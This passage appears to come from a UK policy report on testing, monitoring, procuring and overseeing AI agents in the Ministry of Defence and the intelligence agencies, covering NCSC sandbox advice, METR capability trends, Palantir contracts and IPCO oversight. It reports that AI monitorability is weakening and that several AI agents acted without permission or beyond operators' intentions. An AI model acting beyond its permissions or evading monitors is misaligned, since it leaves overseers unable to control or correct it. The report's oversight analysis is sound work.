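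The MOD could reduce this problem by running the agent "in shadow", where it works alongside human planners on live information but has no power to carry out its plans. The information would contain no clues because it would be real. Testers would still need an isolated copy of the systems the agent will use, because a shadow run cannot show what the agent would do with its tools.

### Monitoring after the tests

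Some failures will get through any test, so it also matters how an agent is monitored in use. A common method is to have a second AI model read the agent's actions and the reasoning the agent writes down as it works. On 2 December 2026, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that several of the properties that make this possible are weakening. In the full study, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that some were weakening faster than they had expected.

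These findings concern advanced models in general, and a simple agent with few permissions may still be easy to monitor. But the findings weaken the case for rating an agent as low risk because it is monitored. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) acknowledges that researchers do not yet understand the limits of many monitoring methods. A team that relies on a monitor should therefore have to plant forbidden actions, report how many the monitor catches, and repeat the test with every new model.

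The NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, also warned that detecting an AI incident afterwards "will not be enough", UK Defence Journal reported. On 4 August, after several incidents in which AI models had acted without permission on the open internet, he called for strong safeguards from the outset.

The agency's interim advice on AI agents goes into much more detail, as Turner, in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, explains. It recommends that organisations:

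- decide how much autonomy the agent needs, and write down the "red lines" it must not cross
- run it in a sandbox, an isolated environment that blocks every network connection except those on an approved list
- give it an identity of its own, with only the permissions its task requires
- keep logs that nobody can alter
- make sure that staff can stop it immediately.

The NCSC warns organisations not to rely on written instructions alone to limit an agent. On a long task, an agent may compress its record of what it has read and lose an important limit. The payment system, rather than the agent's instructions, should therefore enforce a spending cap for the Army's ordering agent.

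The advice also includes a four-level scale for network restrictions. An agent at the lowest level has unrestricted access, while one at the highest uses a model on local computers and has no outside connection. The highest level would suit an agent that drafts plans on a secret network, and also stop a supplier from changing the model without the MOD's knowledge. It would suit UK Commando Force less well, because software like Cobalt is meant to connect everything the force has.

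Stopping an agent can be riskier in the field than in an office. If staff stop it after it has moved the fuel but before it has moved the lorries, a unit may be stranded. Testers should rehearse stopping the agent and check that people can finish the job by hand.

The advice does not bind the MOD, and the NCSC intends to replace it with formal guidance. But it is more specific about agents than JSP 936. The MOD could adopt most of it now by requiring it for any agent that can act on a live network.

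### How quickly the models change

METR, an American non-profit organisation that evaluates AI, measures tasks by how long a skilled person takes to do them. It estimates the length of task that a model can complete on half of its attempts. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months.

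At that rate, the length would double nearly seven times, or grow about a hundredfold, in the two years allowed between reviews of JSP 936. The table applies the same calculation to other intervals in defence. The last column uses the slower trend that METR (2026) gave for 2019 to 2025, when the length doubled about every seven months.

| Interval | Months | Increase at the latest rate | Increase at the older rate |
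|---|---|---|---|
| Knighton's limit for updating assumptions about AI | 6 | About 3 times | About 2 times |
| Longest planned Taskforce RAID sprint | 9 | About 6 times | About 2½ times |
| RAISOs' annual statements | 12 | About 10 times | About 3 times |
| Maximum gap between reviews of JSP 936 | 24 | About 100 times | About 11 times |

Even at the older rate, a policy that described the limits of AI at the start of the two years would be badly out of date by the end. Principles last longer; for example, the rule that someone must be accountable for each risk is as useful for a model that can work for a week as for one that can work for an hour.

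The figures are not a forecast of what military agents will be able to do. METR's tasks are largely software tasks with answers that a computer can check, and few resemble a battle in which the enemy is hiding, jamming signals and deceiving. Models also do less well where success depends on judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of them useful. A commander choosing between two plans needs that kind of judgement, and would hardly accept an agent that failed half the time.

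The measure is uncertain. The trend depends somewhat on which tasks it includes, and by January 2026 METR had timed people on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the times for the rest. Defence testers will face the same difficulty, because they can compare an agent with staff officers only if somebody releases the officers for days at a time to do the work.

An AI agent in service keeps much the same abilities unless someone changes its model, even as newer models appear. But the replacement a supplier offers, the AI an attacker can use against the agent, and the conditions it works in all change. It makes sense to retest the agent when they do, as well as at regular intervals.

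### Who should test, and when

The existing bodies could do most of this work if the MOD gave each a definite role. The table shows one way to assign these roles for agents that affect the use of force or can act on important networks.

| When | Who tests | What they test | What happens if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before purchase | AISI, or a certified company working to MOD criteria | The model: bypasses, deception and changed behaviour under test | The MOD chooses another model |
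| Before connection to live systems | Dstl or the DAIC, with advice from the NCSC | The whole agent, in isolation, with its real tools and permissions | It gets fewer permissions, or none |
| Before handover | A team from outside the project, with the future users | A shadow run, planted errors and an emergency stop | The receiving RAISO refuses the handover |
| After a significant change | The team that tested the affected part | The earlier tests again, and new ones for the change | The old version stays, or the agent comes out of use |

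A failed test should block the agent by default. At present a project team can receive a bad result and argue that the remaining risk is acceptable, so the tester has to persuade people who want the system. It would be better if the team had to ask a minister in writing for an exception, which the minister could still grant quickly in a war. Dstl and DAIC staff may find it hard to defy the department that employs them, so they should send the results of failed tests to an independent inspector with the power to halt a project.

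An agent should be retested when it gets a new model, a new tool or wider permissions, and after a serious incident. Approval should also expire after a fixed period, perhaps six months for agents on important networks, because attackers' methods change even when the agent does not. Automatic tests and a much longer limit could be enough for an agent that only drafts job adverts.

Full retests would be expensive. To be 95% confident that an agent fails less than 1% of the time, testers need about 300 independent trials without a failure. If an expert took two hours to check each trial, the work would take 600 hours. At £75 an hour, that would cost £45,000, a fifth of what the MOD is paying for Project Strong. Small projects will rarely choose to spend that much, so the MOD should pay for tests from a central fund.

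Four full-time testers would need about a month to complete those 300 trials. Once the Arondite contract makes models easy to swap, some suppliers may offer a better model before the testers have finished testing the previous one. The MOD will sometimes have to keep the older model in its most dangerous agents because it has not yet tested the new one.

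## How responsibility is divided between the state and its suppliers

The JSP 936 directive binds the MOD's own staff. A company that sells the department an agent takes on the directive's duties only if an MOD buyer writes them into the contract. The contract also determines whether the supplier must keep providing an older model, and the MOD can keep that model in an agent only if the supplier does.

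### What suppliers and buyers have to do under JSP 936

The Ministry of Defence (MOD) requires the same level of confidence in AI it buys as in AI it builds. It warns its teams that they may need extra assurance staff of their own when a supplier's evidence falls short. Buyers must make suppliers show that they have the people, processes and experience for the job. A supplier that builds on another company's software must explain convincingly why the result can still be trusted. There must be a record of where all training and test data came from, including whether its use was legal and met the MOD's ethical policy.

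Few agents built on a commercial language model could meet the requirement on data. Developers train these models on enormous amounts of text and rarely publish a full list of its sources. Most teams that buy such an agent will probably have to depart from the requirement and manage the extra risk.

The MOD is less strict about what happens after delivery. When drawing up contracts, officials "should" consider long-term support, access to the data, algorithms and models, and who owns them. They "should" also check whether another country's export controls could stop the MOD from maintaining, changing or using the system. These are only recommendations, although CSIS describes them as requirements. The MOD can therefore sign a contract that covers none of these points.

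A RAISO's duty to check that foreign AI meets British policy applies even if the MOD plans to train the AI further. But the RAISO has no authority over a developer in California. If the developer does not provide evidence that its AI complies, the only options are to persuade the buyer to insist on it, to accept the gap as a risk, or to do without the system.

### Who knows, who can change things and who answers

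Several companies may have worked on an agent before a soldier uses it. The table shows a typical chain for an agent that runs on a commercial model. The details will vary with the contract.

| Who | What evidence they hold | What they can change | What they answer for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Training records and its own safety tests | The model, at any time unless a contract fixes the version | Whatever it promised its direct customer, often the integrator |
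| Integrator, the company that builds the agent | Tests of the agent, its instructions and its tools | The agent's software, and often the choice of model | Delivering what the MOD's contract specifies |
| Buyer: the project team and its senior responsible owner | The risk assessment and independent test results | The agent's purpose, permissions and limits | The decision to buy it and put it forward for approval |
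| Operator | What appeared on the screen, and any logs they can open | Only the settings the buyer has left open | Using the agent within its limits |
| Commander | Monitoring reports and operational records | Where and when the agent works, and whether it works at all | The orders given, and whether they were lawful |

The companies know most about why an agent behaves as it does, but the operator and commander bear the consequences. The MOD requires someone to be accountable for each contributing factor, which keeps the operator from taking all the blame. However, it can give these duties only to its own people, so an official could be held accountable for training data that a foreign company has never let anyone in Britain see.

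A contract can make a supplier pay for a fault. Payment is an adequate remedy when a supplier delivers the wrong spare parts, although commercial contracts commonly cap the amount. If an attack is unlawful, the state and the people who ordered it remain responsible, and no contract can transfer that responsibility to a software company.

In disputes over responsibility, evidence can matter more than money. In a June 2026 debate about Palantir, a member of the House of Lords wanted to avoid "a future Fujitsu-style scandal", according to Westminster Brief's *Palantir* (2026). Fujitsu supplied Horizon, the accounting software whose faults led the Post Office to prosecute innocent sub-postmasters. The Post Office insisted that the system was reliable, and the people it accused could not get the records that would have cleared them. An officer blamed for an AI agent's mistake would be in a similar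 position if only the supplier held the logs, so the MOD should have its own copy.

### Where standard contracts fall short

The MOD builds its contracts from standard conditions called DEFCONs. CSIS found that the conditions on intellectual property were written for patents, designs and technical documents, and do not properly cover the components of an AI system.

The most important of these are the model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Without them, the MOD cannot run the model if the supplier withdraws it. Without the training data, it may not be able to find out why a model keeps missing one type of vehicle, or to retrain it. JSP 936 tells buyers to consider access to both, but CSIS points out that access still depends on the supplier's cooperation, so the MOD could be left without it if the supplier refuses or goes bankrupt.

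JSP 936 requires continuing assurance whenever somebody modifies a model, but CSIS found that neither this requirement nor the duty to monitor performance has yet become a concrete contract term. Contracts too often treat upkeep as an optional extra, so a project that has spent its budget on the agent has no money left to check it.

Better terms also depend on buyers who understand them. CSIS cites the Defence Committee's finding that AI expertise had limited influence on decisions about what to buy. The MOD has started to address this through Commercial X, a procurement team that helped write a training package called "How to buy AI". CSIS recommends basic AI training for every procurement officer, because AI is increasingly built into products that aren't sold as AI. JSP 936 already requires teams without the necessary skills to bring in outside organisations to supervise and train them.

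Faster procurement makes these issues more pressing. Since April 2026 the MOD has had a three-month fast lane for buying software and AI. Its contracts worth more than £20 million had previously taken an average of six and a half years to award. Faster buying is welcome, but three months is too short for each team to write its own clauses on model weights. Standard clauses would help both the MOD and small suppliers that cannot afford many lawyers.

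CSIS proposes several safeguards for contracts with AI suppliers. A neutral third party would hold the model's weights and training data in escrow and release them to the MOD if the supplier failed. "Step-in rights" would let the MOD take over the work, and the contract would name a successor in advance. Suppliers would have to give notice before withdrawing or materially changing a service, and disclose whose models and components they use and which countries the computers are in.

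I would expect suppliers to react very differently to these terms.

A small British firm that depends on the MOD may well accept escrow, though CSIS notes that some small firms need to keep their intellectual property to survive. A leading American developer is unlikely to hand over its model weights, which are among its most valuable assets. The MOD would do better to demand weights only for specialised models, such as those that recognise targets, and to negotiate a fixed version and a long notice period for general-purpose models.

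### Palantir's agreements with the MOD

Palantir's software combines data from many sources and helps staff plan operations. The MOD has worked with the company since at least 2015. An agreement covering the whole department was worth £75 million over three years to November 2025, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Palantir Technologies UK Ltd / UK MoD Enterprise Agreement* (2023). On 30 December 2025 the MOD signed a follow-on worth £240.6 million, which runs from April 2026 to March 2029. The average annual cost has risen from £25 million to about £80 million. The MOD spent about £249 million on Palantir from 2015 to 2026, according to Colbert (2026) in *Revealed*, so the new agreement is worth nearly as much as all the earlier spending.

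The Ministry of Defence (MOD) awarded its Palantir contract without a competition. *UK5* (2025), a notice the MOD published before signing, states that only Palantir could license the architecture on which the department's data analysis runs. According to the notice, another supplier would have to rebuild the architecture and have it accredited again for secret work, and the change would require retraining staff, disrupt operations and make it harder to work with NATO allies. These are recognised grounds for a direct award under the Procurement Act 2023, as UK Defence Journal's *MOD confirms Palantir contract was direct award* explains. John Healey, then Defence Secretary, made the decision, and the Treasury, the Cabinet Office and the technology department approved it beforehand, according to Parallel Parliament's *Palantir* (2026).

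The MOD's reasons may all be true. A headquarters that lost its main data platform for a year would be worse off than one that paid too much for it. But those reasons also imply that the MOD can't leave Palantir, and by March 2029 even more staff will have trained on the company's software. Unless the MOD uses the next two years to make switching easier, it could give the same reasons again then.

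Little is public about how the Ministry of Defence (MOD) checks Palantir's software. *MOD Palantir Enterprise Agreement* (2026) lists performance indicators that the department will report on quarterly. They cover whether the platform is available, how quickly Palantir responds to problems, whether it meets each programme's requirements, and social commitments such as creating jobs. None of the published indicators mentions accuracy, tests of AI or changes to models.

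The contract itself may include such duties, but outsiders could not check. The law required the MOD to publish the contract within 90 days or give its reasons for withholding it. *MoD failed to publish £240m Palantir contract* (Amin, 2026) reported on 12 November that the contract was still unpublished more than six months after the deadline. An official blamed an "admin error", and the MOD said a redacted copy would appear "imminently".

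MPs have also been unable to find out how the MOD could leave the supplier. In the Commons debate of February 2026, recorded by Parallel Parliament, Lauren Sullivan and Martin Wrigley each asked Luke Pollard whether there was an exit strategy. Pollard said the MOD took dependence on one supplier seriously, kept all contracts under review and wanted more British companies to compete, but he did not describe a strategy. In March, according to Parallel Parliament, he declined to say whether the MOD had contingency plans because it does not comment on "hypothetical scenarios".

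The health service has been more open about its own Palantir contract. Ministers' answers published by UK Parliament refer to arrangements for managing an exit and to rights in products built for the NHS. Another answer mentions a right to suspend or end the service if Palantir breaches its obligations. The MOD has more secrets to protect than the NHS, but disclosing that a contract has an exit clause would not help an enemy.

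Leaving a contract takes time, even with an exit clause. The government intends to keep Palantir's NHS platform until 2029 and to open the competition for a new contract in late 2027, according to *UK to end Palantir's NHS contract in 2029, not now* (Stan, 2026). The MOD's agreement also ends in 2029. If the MOD wants a real choice of supplier by then, it should start its own competition at about the same time as the NHS, or earlier, because a replacement would need accreditation for secret work.

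Amin and Geoghegan (2026) found in *Revealed* that Palantir also led a review for the MOD on how to buy software. The review began in September 2025, three months before the new agreement. Its report criticised the amount of paperwork and the number of points at which someone could block a purchase. It recommended letting less senior officials approve deals and letting the MOD expand proven contracts without a new competition. The MOD rejected only one of the 35 recommendations outright.

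Suppliers know where purchases get delayed, so it was reasonable to ask them. But a rule that lets the MOD expand existing contracts without competition helps the companies that hold those contracts, and Palantir has one of the largest software contracts. The MOD should have asked someone with nothing to sell to review the recommendations before it acted on them.

It is also unclear who oversees the government's whole relationship with Palantir. Pollard told the Commons that the company was "a strategic supplier to the Ministry of Defence". The Cabinet Office keeps a list of 36 strategic suppliers to government, each with a Crown Representative who oversees its dealings with the state. Palantir is not on the list, although Colbert calculates that public bodies have spent or committed £992 million with the company since 2014. In March 2026 the Cabinet Office said it had no plans to add Palantir.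 A Crown Representative could negotiate for the NHS and the MOD together, which might get both better terms on audit and exit.

### The "kill switch" and quieter forms of dependence

Critics of American suppliers often worry about a "kill switch" that would let a company or its government turn off British systems. Pollard has said that Palantir cannot shut down the MOD's use of its software, or change the department's access to its data, without the MOD's explicit consent. According to Parallel Parliament, he based this on the contract, which includes controls over the systems the software runs on.

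Controlling the computers that run the software protects the MOD better than a supplier's promise in a contract. Software on those computers should keep working during a dispute, as long as it does not need regular contact with the supplier. American law might force the supplier to break its promise, and although the MOD could then sue, compensation would arrive long after the operation that needed the software.

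A complete shutdown is also only one of the possibilities, and probably not the likeliest.

| What a supplier or its government could do | What the MOD would notice | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Cut off a model that runs on the supplier's computers | The agent stops at once | A second model, already tested, or a copy on MOD computers |
| Stop sending updates and security fixes | Nothing at first, then growing weaknesses | Escrow, and the right to let another company maintain the software |
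| Withdraw specialist staff | Faults take longer to repair | Full documentation and trained MOD staff |
| Use export controls to forbid changes or some uses | The MOD cannot adapt the system or take it where it is needed | A check of the controls before purchase |
| Change how the model behaves | Perhaps nothing | A fixed version, and tests before any change |

Such pressure has already affected Britain. In September 2026 a White House request was enough to delay AISI's access to new American models, even though Britain is one of America's closest allies. The delay affected testing, not a military system, but an agent that relied on the newest model would have been exposed to the same kind of decision.

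AI developers also commonly attach usage policies to their models, and these can restrict work on weapons or surveillance. The MOD's purchasing agency uses OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud service, so it may have to comply with conditions from both companies. A company can change its policy without asking Parliament or anyone else in Britain, which makes these policies an odd outside check on the military, though some people will welcome them.

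Usage limits also create a practical risk. A developer may train a model to refuse certain requests, and an agent using that model might meet one partway through a task, which could leave the job half done, as an emergency stop can. Buyers should find out what a model will refuse before they approve it, and testers should include those requests in their trials.

The government's longer-term answer is to build up British suppliers. CSIS lists a £500 million Sovereign AI Unit, which invests in British AI companies, and a March 2026 instruction to departments to prioritise British suppliers of AI. UK Defence Innovation, the MOD unit that helps new technology reach the armed forces, has £400 million a year for innovation of all kinds. About half the companies on the MOD's £900 million framework for decision-support software are small or medium-sized British firms. The contract with Arondite to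 make models easier to swap should also help, but it is worth £3.1 million, just over 1% of the value of the Palantir agreement.

British ownership alone would not remove the dependence. A British company can build its agent on an American model and run it in an American company's data centre, and a foreign buyer can take the company over. CSIS's proposal on disclosure therefore deserves to come first. It costs little, and the MOD cannot decide which dependencies to pay to remove until it knows what they are.

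### An agent whose model changes overnight

Suppose the Army's ordering agent runs on a model that an American developer hosts on its own servers. One night the developer replaces the model with a newer version that is better at most tasks but misreads one column of the Army's stock records. When a depot needs 12 filters, and the manufacturer sells them in packs of ten, the agent now orders 12 packs. By morning it has placed 40 orders, all below the spending cap above which a person must confirm them.

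JSP 936 cannot oblige the developer to tell anyone about the mistake. Unless a contract provides otherwise, the developer might inform the integrator, which might inform the project team, which might inform the brigade using the agent. Routine monitoring should eventually reveal the mistake, but perhaps not until the lorries arrive.

Testers must check both old and new behaviour after an update, but this agent was already placing orders before anyone could start. A new ethical risk assessment is required only if a change in scope or outputs alters the overall risk. The agent's scope has not changed, and nobody has yet noticed the change in its outputs, so the team could honestly conclude that no new assessment was necessary.

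CSIS suggests a faster process for routine updates, such as retraining a model on fresh data for the same job. A new design, a new setting or a change in risk would still need fuller checks. This division makes sense for models that the MOD or its contractor retrains, but it is harder to apply to a commercial model because the developer may not explain what it has changed. The safest rule would be to treat every new version as a material change until the supplier shows otherwise.

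CSIS would also leave decisions on routine retraining to the RAISO, which seems unwise. A RAISO has over 20 AI projects on average, and would have to make about one decision every working day if each project updated its model monthly. The senior responsible owner should decide, on the advice of an independent tester, and tell the RAISO.

The commander can stop using the agent. But if the developer has retired the old model, neither the commander nor the project team can bring it back, so their only way to refuse the new version is to stop using the agent.

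Pollard told MPs that Palantir can make "no changes" without the MOD's consent. He was answering a question about data, so the promise may not cover AI models. If it does, the MOD already has a safeguard with Palantir that the Army lacks in this example. The contract will be a better guide once it is published.

Six terms would settle most of these questions in advance:

- The supplier may not change the model, its instructions or its safety settings without written consent from a named MOD official.
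- It gives at least 30 days' notice of a new version and explains what has changed.
- It keeps the old version running for 90 days after that, or until the MOD has finished its tests if that is sooner.
- The integrator obtains the same promises from the model developer.
- The MOD receives its own logs, which record the version of the model behind every action.
- The supplier pays for losses caused by a change that the MOD did not approve.

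Security fixes need an exception, because an agent with a known weakness may be more dangerous than one with an untested fix. The supplier could install an urgent fix at once if it told the MOD immediately. The agent could then lose its power to place orders until it passed a short test.

The developer might refuse the terms, which would cost money because it would have to run two versions for a time. The Army could still protect itself by testing the agent each morning before it could order anything. Software could give the agent 50 stock problems with known answers and block its access to the ordering system if the results had changed. The problems would have to include some with pack sizes. If the Army could get neither the contract terms nor a reliable daily test, it should let the agent draft orders and have a person place them.

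## How the intelligence agencies' use of AI is overseen

MI5, MI6 and GCHQ also buy AI from outside companies, so they face many of the same contract problems as the Army. But they are not part of the MOD, and JSP 936 does not bind them. Parliament set up a separate system for them by law, under which judges can refuse their requests, inspectors can read their files, and a tribunal can rule against them. Nothing in the MOD's approval chain is as independent. However, Parliament designed this system to control surveillance, and an AI agent can do a great deal with information an agency already has.

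Little is public about how the agencies use AI. In 2024 the heads of MI6 and the CIA said their staff used it to summarise, to suggest ideas and to find key information in "a sea of data", according to Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*. The campaign group thinks agencies probably also use AI to map people's relationships, predict their movements and identify targets. It inferred this from leaked documents, procurement notices, official statements and other countries' practice, which makes such uses plausible in Britain but does not prove them.

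### What sets off each check

Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, an agency needs a warrant to intercept messages, hack into a device or keep a "bulk personal dataset", a large collection of records mostly about people of no interest to the agency. A Secretary of State must decide that the warrant is necessary and proportionate, meaning that the likely benefit justifies the intrusion. A judicial commissioner, a current or former senior judge, must then approve the minister's decision. In an emergency the agency can start before the commissioner has approved the warrant, but the commissioner must review it within three working days and can cancel it.

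Some activities need less approval. For national security purposes, an agency can find out who phoned whom with only the approval of one of its own senior officers. Since 2024 the agencies can also authorise themselves to keep datasets in which people have little or no expectation of privacy, provided a commissioner has approved that category of dataset.

The judicial commissioners work within IPCO, which Sir Brian Leveson heads. IPCO also inspects about 600 public authorities, including the police, to check how they use their powers. IPCO's *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025) records over 300,000 authorisations and 393 inspections in 2024. It also describes the first time a public authority refused to show Leveson documents. The Foreign Secretary of the day refused in 2023, Leveson challenged the decision, and the documents arrived in September 2024, at least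 eight months after the refusal.

Anyone who believes an agency has acted unlawfully towards them can complain to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal. The Tribunal can sometimes make the government disclose more than it wants to. In November 2026, for example, it ordered ministers to say whether they had issued a secret order to Apple, according to Privacy International's *Win! Tribunal orders UK Government to come clean about secret order*. But people will only complain if they suspect something, and the Joint Committee on Human Rights found that they often don't know when AI affects their rights.

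The Intelligence and Security Committee, a group of MPs and peers, oversees seven organisations. Its *Annual Report 2023–2025* (2025) lists the three agencies, Defence Intelligence (part of the MOD), and teams in the Cabinet Office and Home Office.

| Check | What sets it off | What it can do | Would an agent working on stored data set it off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minister and judicial commissioner | A request to intercept, hack or keep a bulk dataset | Refuse the warrant | Not usually, unless the agent needs new data |
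| IPCO inspection | IPCO's programme of visits | Examine records, criticise and recommend changes | Yes, if the agency used its surveillance powers to get the data |
| Investigatory Powers Tribunal | A complaint | Cancel warrants, order the destruction of data, award compensation | Only if the person affected suspects something |
| Intelligence and Security Committee | The committee's choice of subject | Question the agencies and report | Only if the committee asks about it |
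| Information Commissioner | A complaint, or the Commissioner's own concerns | Little, where the national security exemption applies | Rarely |

### An agent that collects nothing new

An agency does not need a new warrant for every search of data it already holds. When it has intercepted messages in bulk, staff may select them for examination only for an approved purpose, and each selection must be necessary and proportionate. They need a further warrant to read the messages of someone they know to be in the British Islands. These limits rely on someone making a judgement each time. An analyst who runs 50 searches a day can give a reason for each one, but an AI agent might run 50,000, and the only reasons on file might be ones it generated itself.

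It is also unclear whether material counts as "examined" when only software has read it. If an AI agent reads a million messages and shows an analyst ten, the agency could argue that it selected only those ten for examination. A critic would reply that the AI agent had intruded on the privacy of everyone whose messages it read. IPCO could settle this by telling the agencies which interpretation its inspectors will use.

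Linking data raises a similar problem. A phone record, a flight and a bank payment may together reveal an illness or an affair that none would reveal alone. The agency may need a warrant to keep each dataset, but not necessarily another to combine them. If the AI agent then stores its conclusions about thousands of people, that store might itself be a bulk personal dataset. But the Act covers information that an agency "obtains", and lawyers could disagree about whether that includes information its own software has written.

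The authorisation an AI agent needs depends on what it does. Hacking a device needs a warrant whether a person or a program does it. The law is less clear about conversations. An officer who befriends a suspect under a false name needs authorisation as a covert human intelligence source, but the law defines a source as a person. If an AI agent held the conversation, the agency might treat the officer running it as the source, or might decide that those rules did not apply. Treating the officer as the source is safer, because the suspect is deceived either way.

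A warrant also depends on the agency knowing what it is asking permission to do. In *Artificial intelligence update*, Narayan (2026) told the Commons in September that AI agents had gone beyond what their operators intended in several incidents that summer, including the one at AISI. An agent with access to intercepted messages could likewise break the terms of a warrant without any officer having decided to.

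### A worked example: the wrong people at the border

GCHQ has already made the kind of mistake that an AI agent could repeat. *British spy agency cannot account for thousands of data storage devices* (Martin, 2026) describes IPCO's report for 2025, which disclosed that GCHQ had wrongly linked a small number of innocent people to terrorism because an unusual internet application had made its method of discovering new targets unreliable. On five occasions, officers stopped people at ports or airports, copied their devices and took their biometrics. IPCO concluded that GCHQ could not have foreseen the problem. Martin does not mention any use of AI.

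Suppose GCHQ gave this work to an AI agent and told it to find unknown associates of a suspected bomb-maker.

1. The agent searches intercepted messages. A minister and a judicial commissioner approved the bulk warrant months ago, and the search serves an approved purpose.
2. It compares the results with travel records that GCHQ already has a warrant to keep.
3. It combines everything and gives each person a score. Nobody outside GCHQ has to approve this.
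4. It asks for the phone records of the people with the highest scores. A senior officer in the agency approves the request.
5. It drafts an alert for the police, who can question travellers under counter-terrorism law without reasonable suspicion.

No judge considers any of the travellers at any point between the agent's instruction and the airport. The same could happen with a human analyst, but an agent could do it to far more people. Suppose it screens a million people, 100 of whom are associates, and it finds 90 of them but wrongly flags one in a thousand of the others. It would list about 1,000 innocent people alongside the 90 associates, so only about 8% of the names would be right. Officers who could check 20 names a week would need about a year to finish, and might be tempted to send some names to the border unchecked.

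Afterwards, IPCO might come across the case in an inspection. It must tell people about serious errors that affected them if doing so is in the public interest. But the law defines an error as a failure to follow the rules, so an agent that followed every rule and reached the wrong conclusion may not have made one. As IPCO said of the GCHQ case, "intelligence can sometimes simply be wrong". EconoTimes' *UK Minister Defends Investigatory Powers as Act's 10th Anniversary Nears* (2026) reports that four errors met IPCO's definition of serious in 2025. A complete count of such errors still might not show how often lawful analysis led to an innocent person.

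GCHQ could reduce the danger by having a named analyst check the evidence before steps four and five, and by recording how many names the analyst rejects.

### Data protection and its exemptions

The intelligence agencies have their own data protection rules, in Part 4 of the Data Protection Act 2018. They must use personal data lawfully and fairly, keep it accurate and hold it no longer than necessary. The Act also restricts decisions that significantly affect someone and are based entirely on automated processing, unless another law allows them. This rule could be important for AI agents, but an agency may be able to avoid it by having an officer approve the agent's proposal.

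An agency can also set aside most of these rules where national security requires it, although it still needs a lawful basis for using the data. A minister can sign a certificate that counts as conclusive evidence that the exemption is necessary. Someone directly affected can appeal to a tribunal, but only if they know about the certificate. The Information Commissioner publishes a record of certificates, leaving out details that would harm security if published.

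The exemption can also remove the Commissioner's powers to demand information, inspect a system or order an agency to stop. The Commissioner can still give advice and raise concerns with IPCO, under a 2021 agreement on cooperation listed in IPCO's *Policy Documents*. An agency cannot honestly claim the exemption for everything. For example, it would be hard to argue that national security requires exempting payroll records from the rules on accuracy. The exemption is easier to justify for an AI agent that looks for terrorists, because that use is close to the exemption's main purpose.

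The regulator is also being reorganised. The Information Commission is due to take over from the ICO during 2026/27, according to the ICO's *A year in review*. John Edwards resigned as Information Commissioner in June 2026, and Paul Arnold, the chief executive, temporarily took on his responsibilities, according to Stephenson Harwood's *The ICO at a turning point*.

Privacy International argues, in the report that accompanied its study, that the agencies can escape safeguards in data protection, human rights and equality law, and that the Investigatory Powers Act leaves serious gaps. The Human Rights Act does apply to the agencies, but it lets them interfere with privacy when necessary and proportionate. The group wants to ban some uses of AI, especially in automated decisions. A narrow ban on software deciding by itself to put someone under surveillance or have them stopped would change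 little for the agencies if, as the law now assumes, people already make those decisions.

### What IPCO has said about AI

IPCO (2025) published its "scope of interest" in AI in March 2025. It mainly wants to know whether AI lets authorities investigate more people, and how it changes the intrusion into their privacy. The scope covers tools that support warrant applications, help carry out surveillance, analyse the results or decide what to keep and delete. It also covers autonomous systems, including the agent in the example, and AI features in ordinary software, which JSP 936 partly excludes.

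IPCO is interested only in AI that authorities use in connection with investigatory powers. An AI agent that writes assessments from newspapers, or helps MI6 choose whom to recruit, might not be covered. Inspectors also use the scope as a basis for gathering information, not as a standard that a system can fail.

AI that helps write warrant applications deserves particular attention because a judicial commissioner has to rely largely on what the application contains. If an AI agent drafted it and left out an innocent explanation for a suspect's behaviour, the commissioner might never find out. The agencies could help by stating in each application whether AI had chosen or summarised the evidence.

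For technical advice IPCO has a Technology Advisory Panel of six experts, whom Computer Weekly describes as academics, former spies and technical specialists. In 2024 its members joined inspections at all three agencies. The Technology Advisory Panel's *AI Proportionality Assessment Aid* (2025) lists questions for every stage in the life of an AI model, and several of them suit agents well:

- Do one model's results go straight into another without human intervention?
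- If the results trigger more data collection or another AI tool, is human judgement involved?
- Does the system produce results too quickly, or in too large a volume, for people to inspect?

An agency that answered these questions honestly would find most of the weak points in the airport example. But it could admit that no human judgement was involved and still go ahead, because the aid is neither IPCO policy nor the legal test of proportionality. IPCO's *Technology Advisory Panel* page says the panel's advice cannot constrain the judicial commissioners either.

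IPCO may also struggle to keep up with its workload. Its budget for 2025/26 was £15.31 million, about 4% less than the year before, while applications for communications data rose by 31.5% between 2020 and 2024. It warned that further cuts could make its inspections less frequent or less thorough. In IPCO's *Publication of Investigatory Powers Commissioner’s 2024 Annual Report*, Leveson said that overseeing AI required more technical expertise at a time when resources were constrained. Inspectors who used to sample the searches of a few hundred analysts may soon have to sample searches that AI agents run continuously.

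### The committee's dispute with the Cabinet Office

In 2025 Parliament's own watchdog, the Intelligence and Security Committee (ISC), published a statement about an "oversight crisis", in which it accused the Cabinet Office of interfering in the committee's office. The Cabinet Office supported the committee's staff, but it also contains two of the organisations the committee oversees. The *ISC Annual Report 2023–2025 Press Notice* (2025) called the situation "critical". According to Asia Pacific Security Magazine, the committee had lost over 40% of its staff, leaving nine, and had a budget of £1.4 million.

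Jarvis (2026), in *Intelligence and Security Committee*, told MPs in April that the Cabinet Office had agreed to the funding increase the committee requested. That should allow the committee to hire people who understand AI, but they will not be fully independent if the Cabinet Office still controls their jobs.

Officials have also complained to The Record about the committee's remit to oversee operational matters, though the law already keeps that remit narrow. Unless the government asks for an inquiry or volunteers the information, the committee may examine an operation only if it and the prime minister agree that the operation has finished and is of significant national interest. An AI agent that runs for years could always count as part of an ongoing operation, which the committee could not examine on its own initiative. Ministers could avoid this by agreeing that the choice and testing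 of an agent are matters of policy.

The committee cannot compel witnesses to attend. When an MP asked for a law to change this, Jarvis replied that the existing Act was designed to give the committee the access it needs.

In January 2026 the committee sent the prime minister a report on cloud technologies, on which modern AI depends, and the government replied in March, according to Starmer (2026), in *Intelligence and Security Committee*. Both documents are secret, so the public cannot tell whether the committee asked about AI agents or what it learned. Publishing a one-page list of the subjects it covered would let Parliament judge whether to ask for more.

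### An evidence file for AI from suppliers

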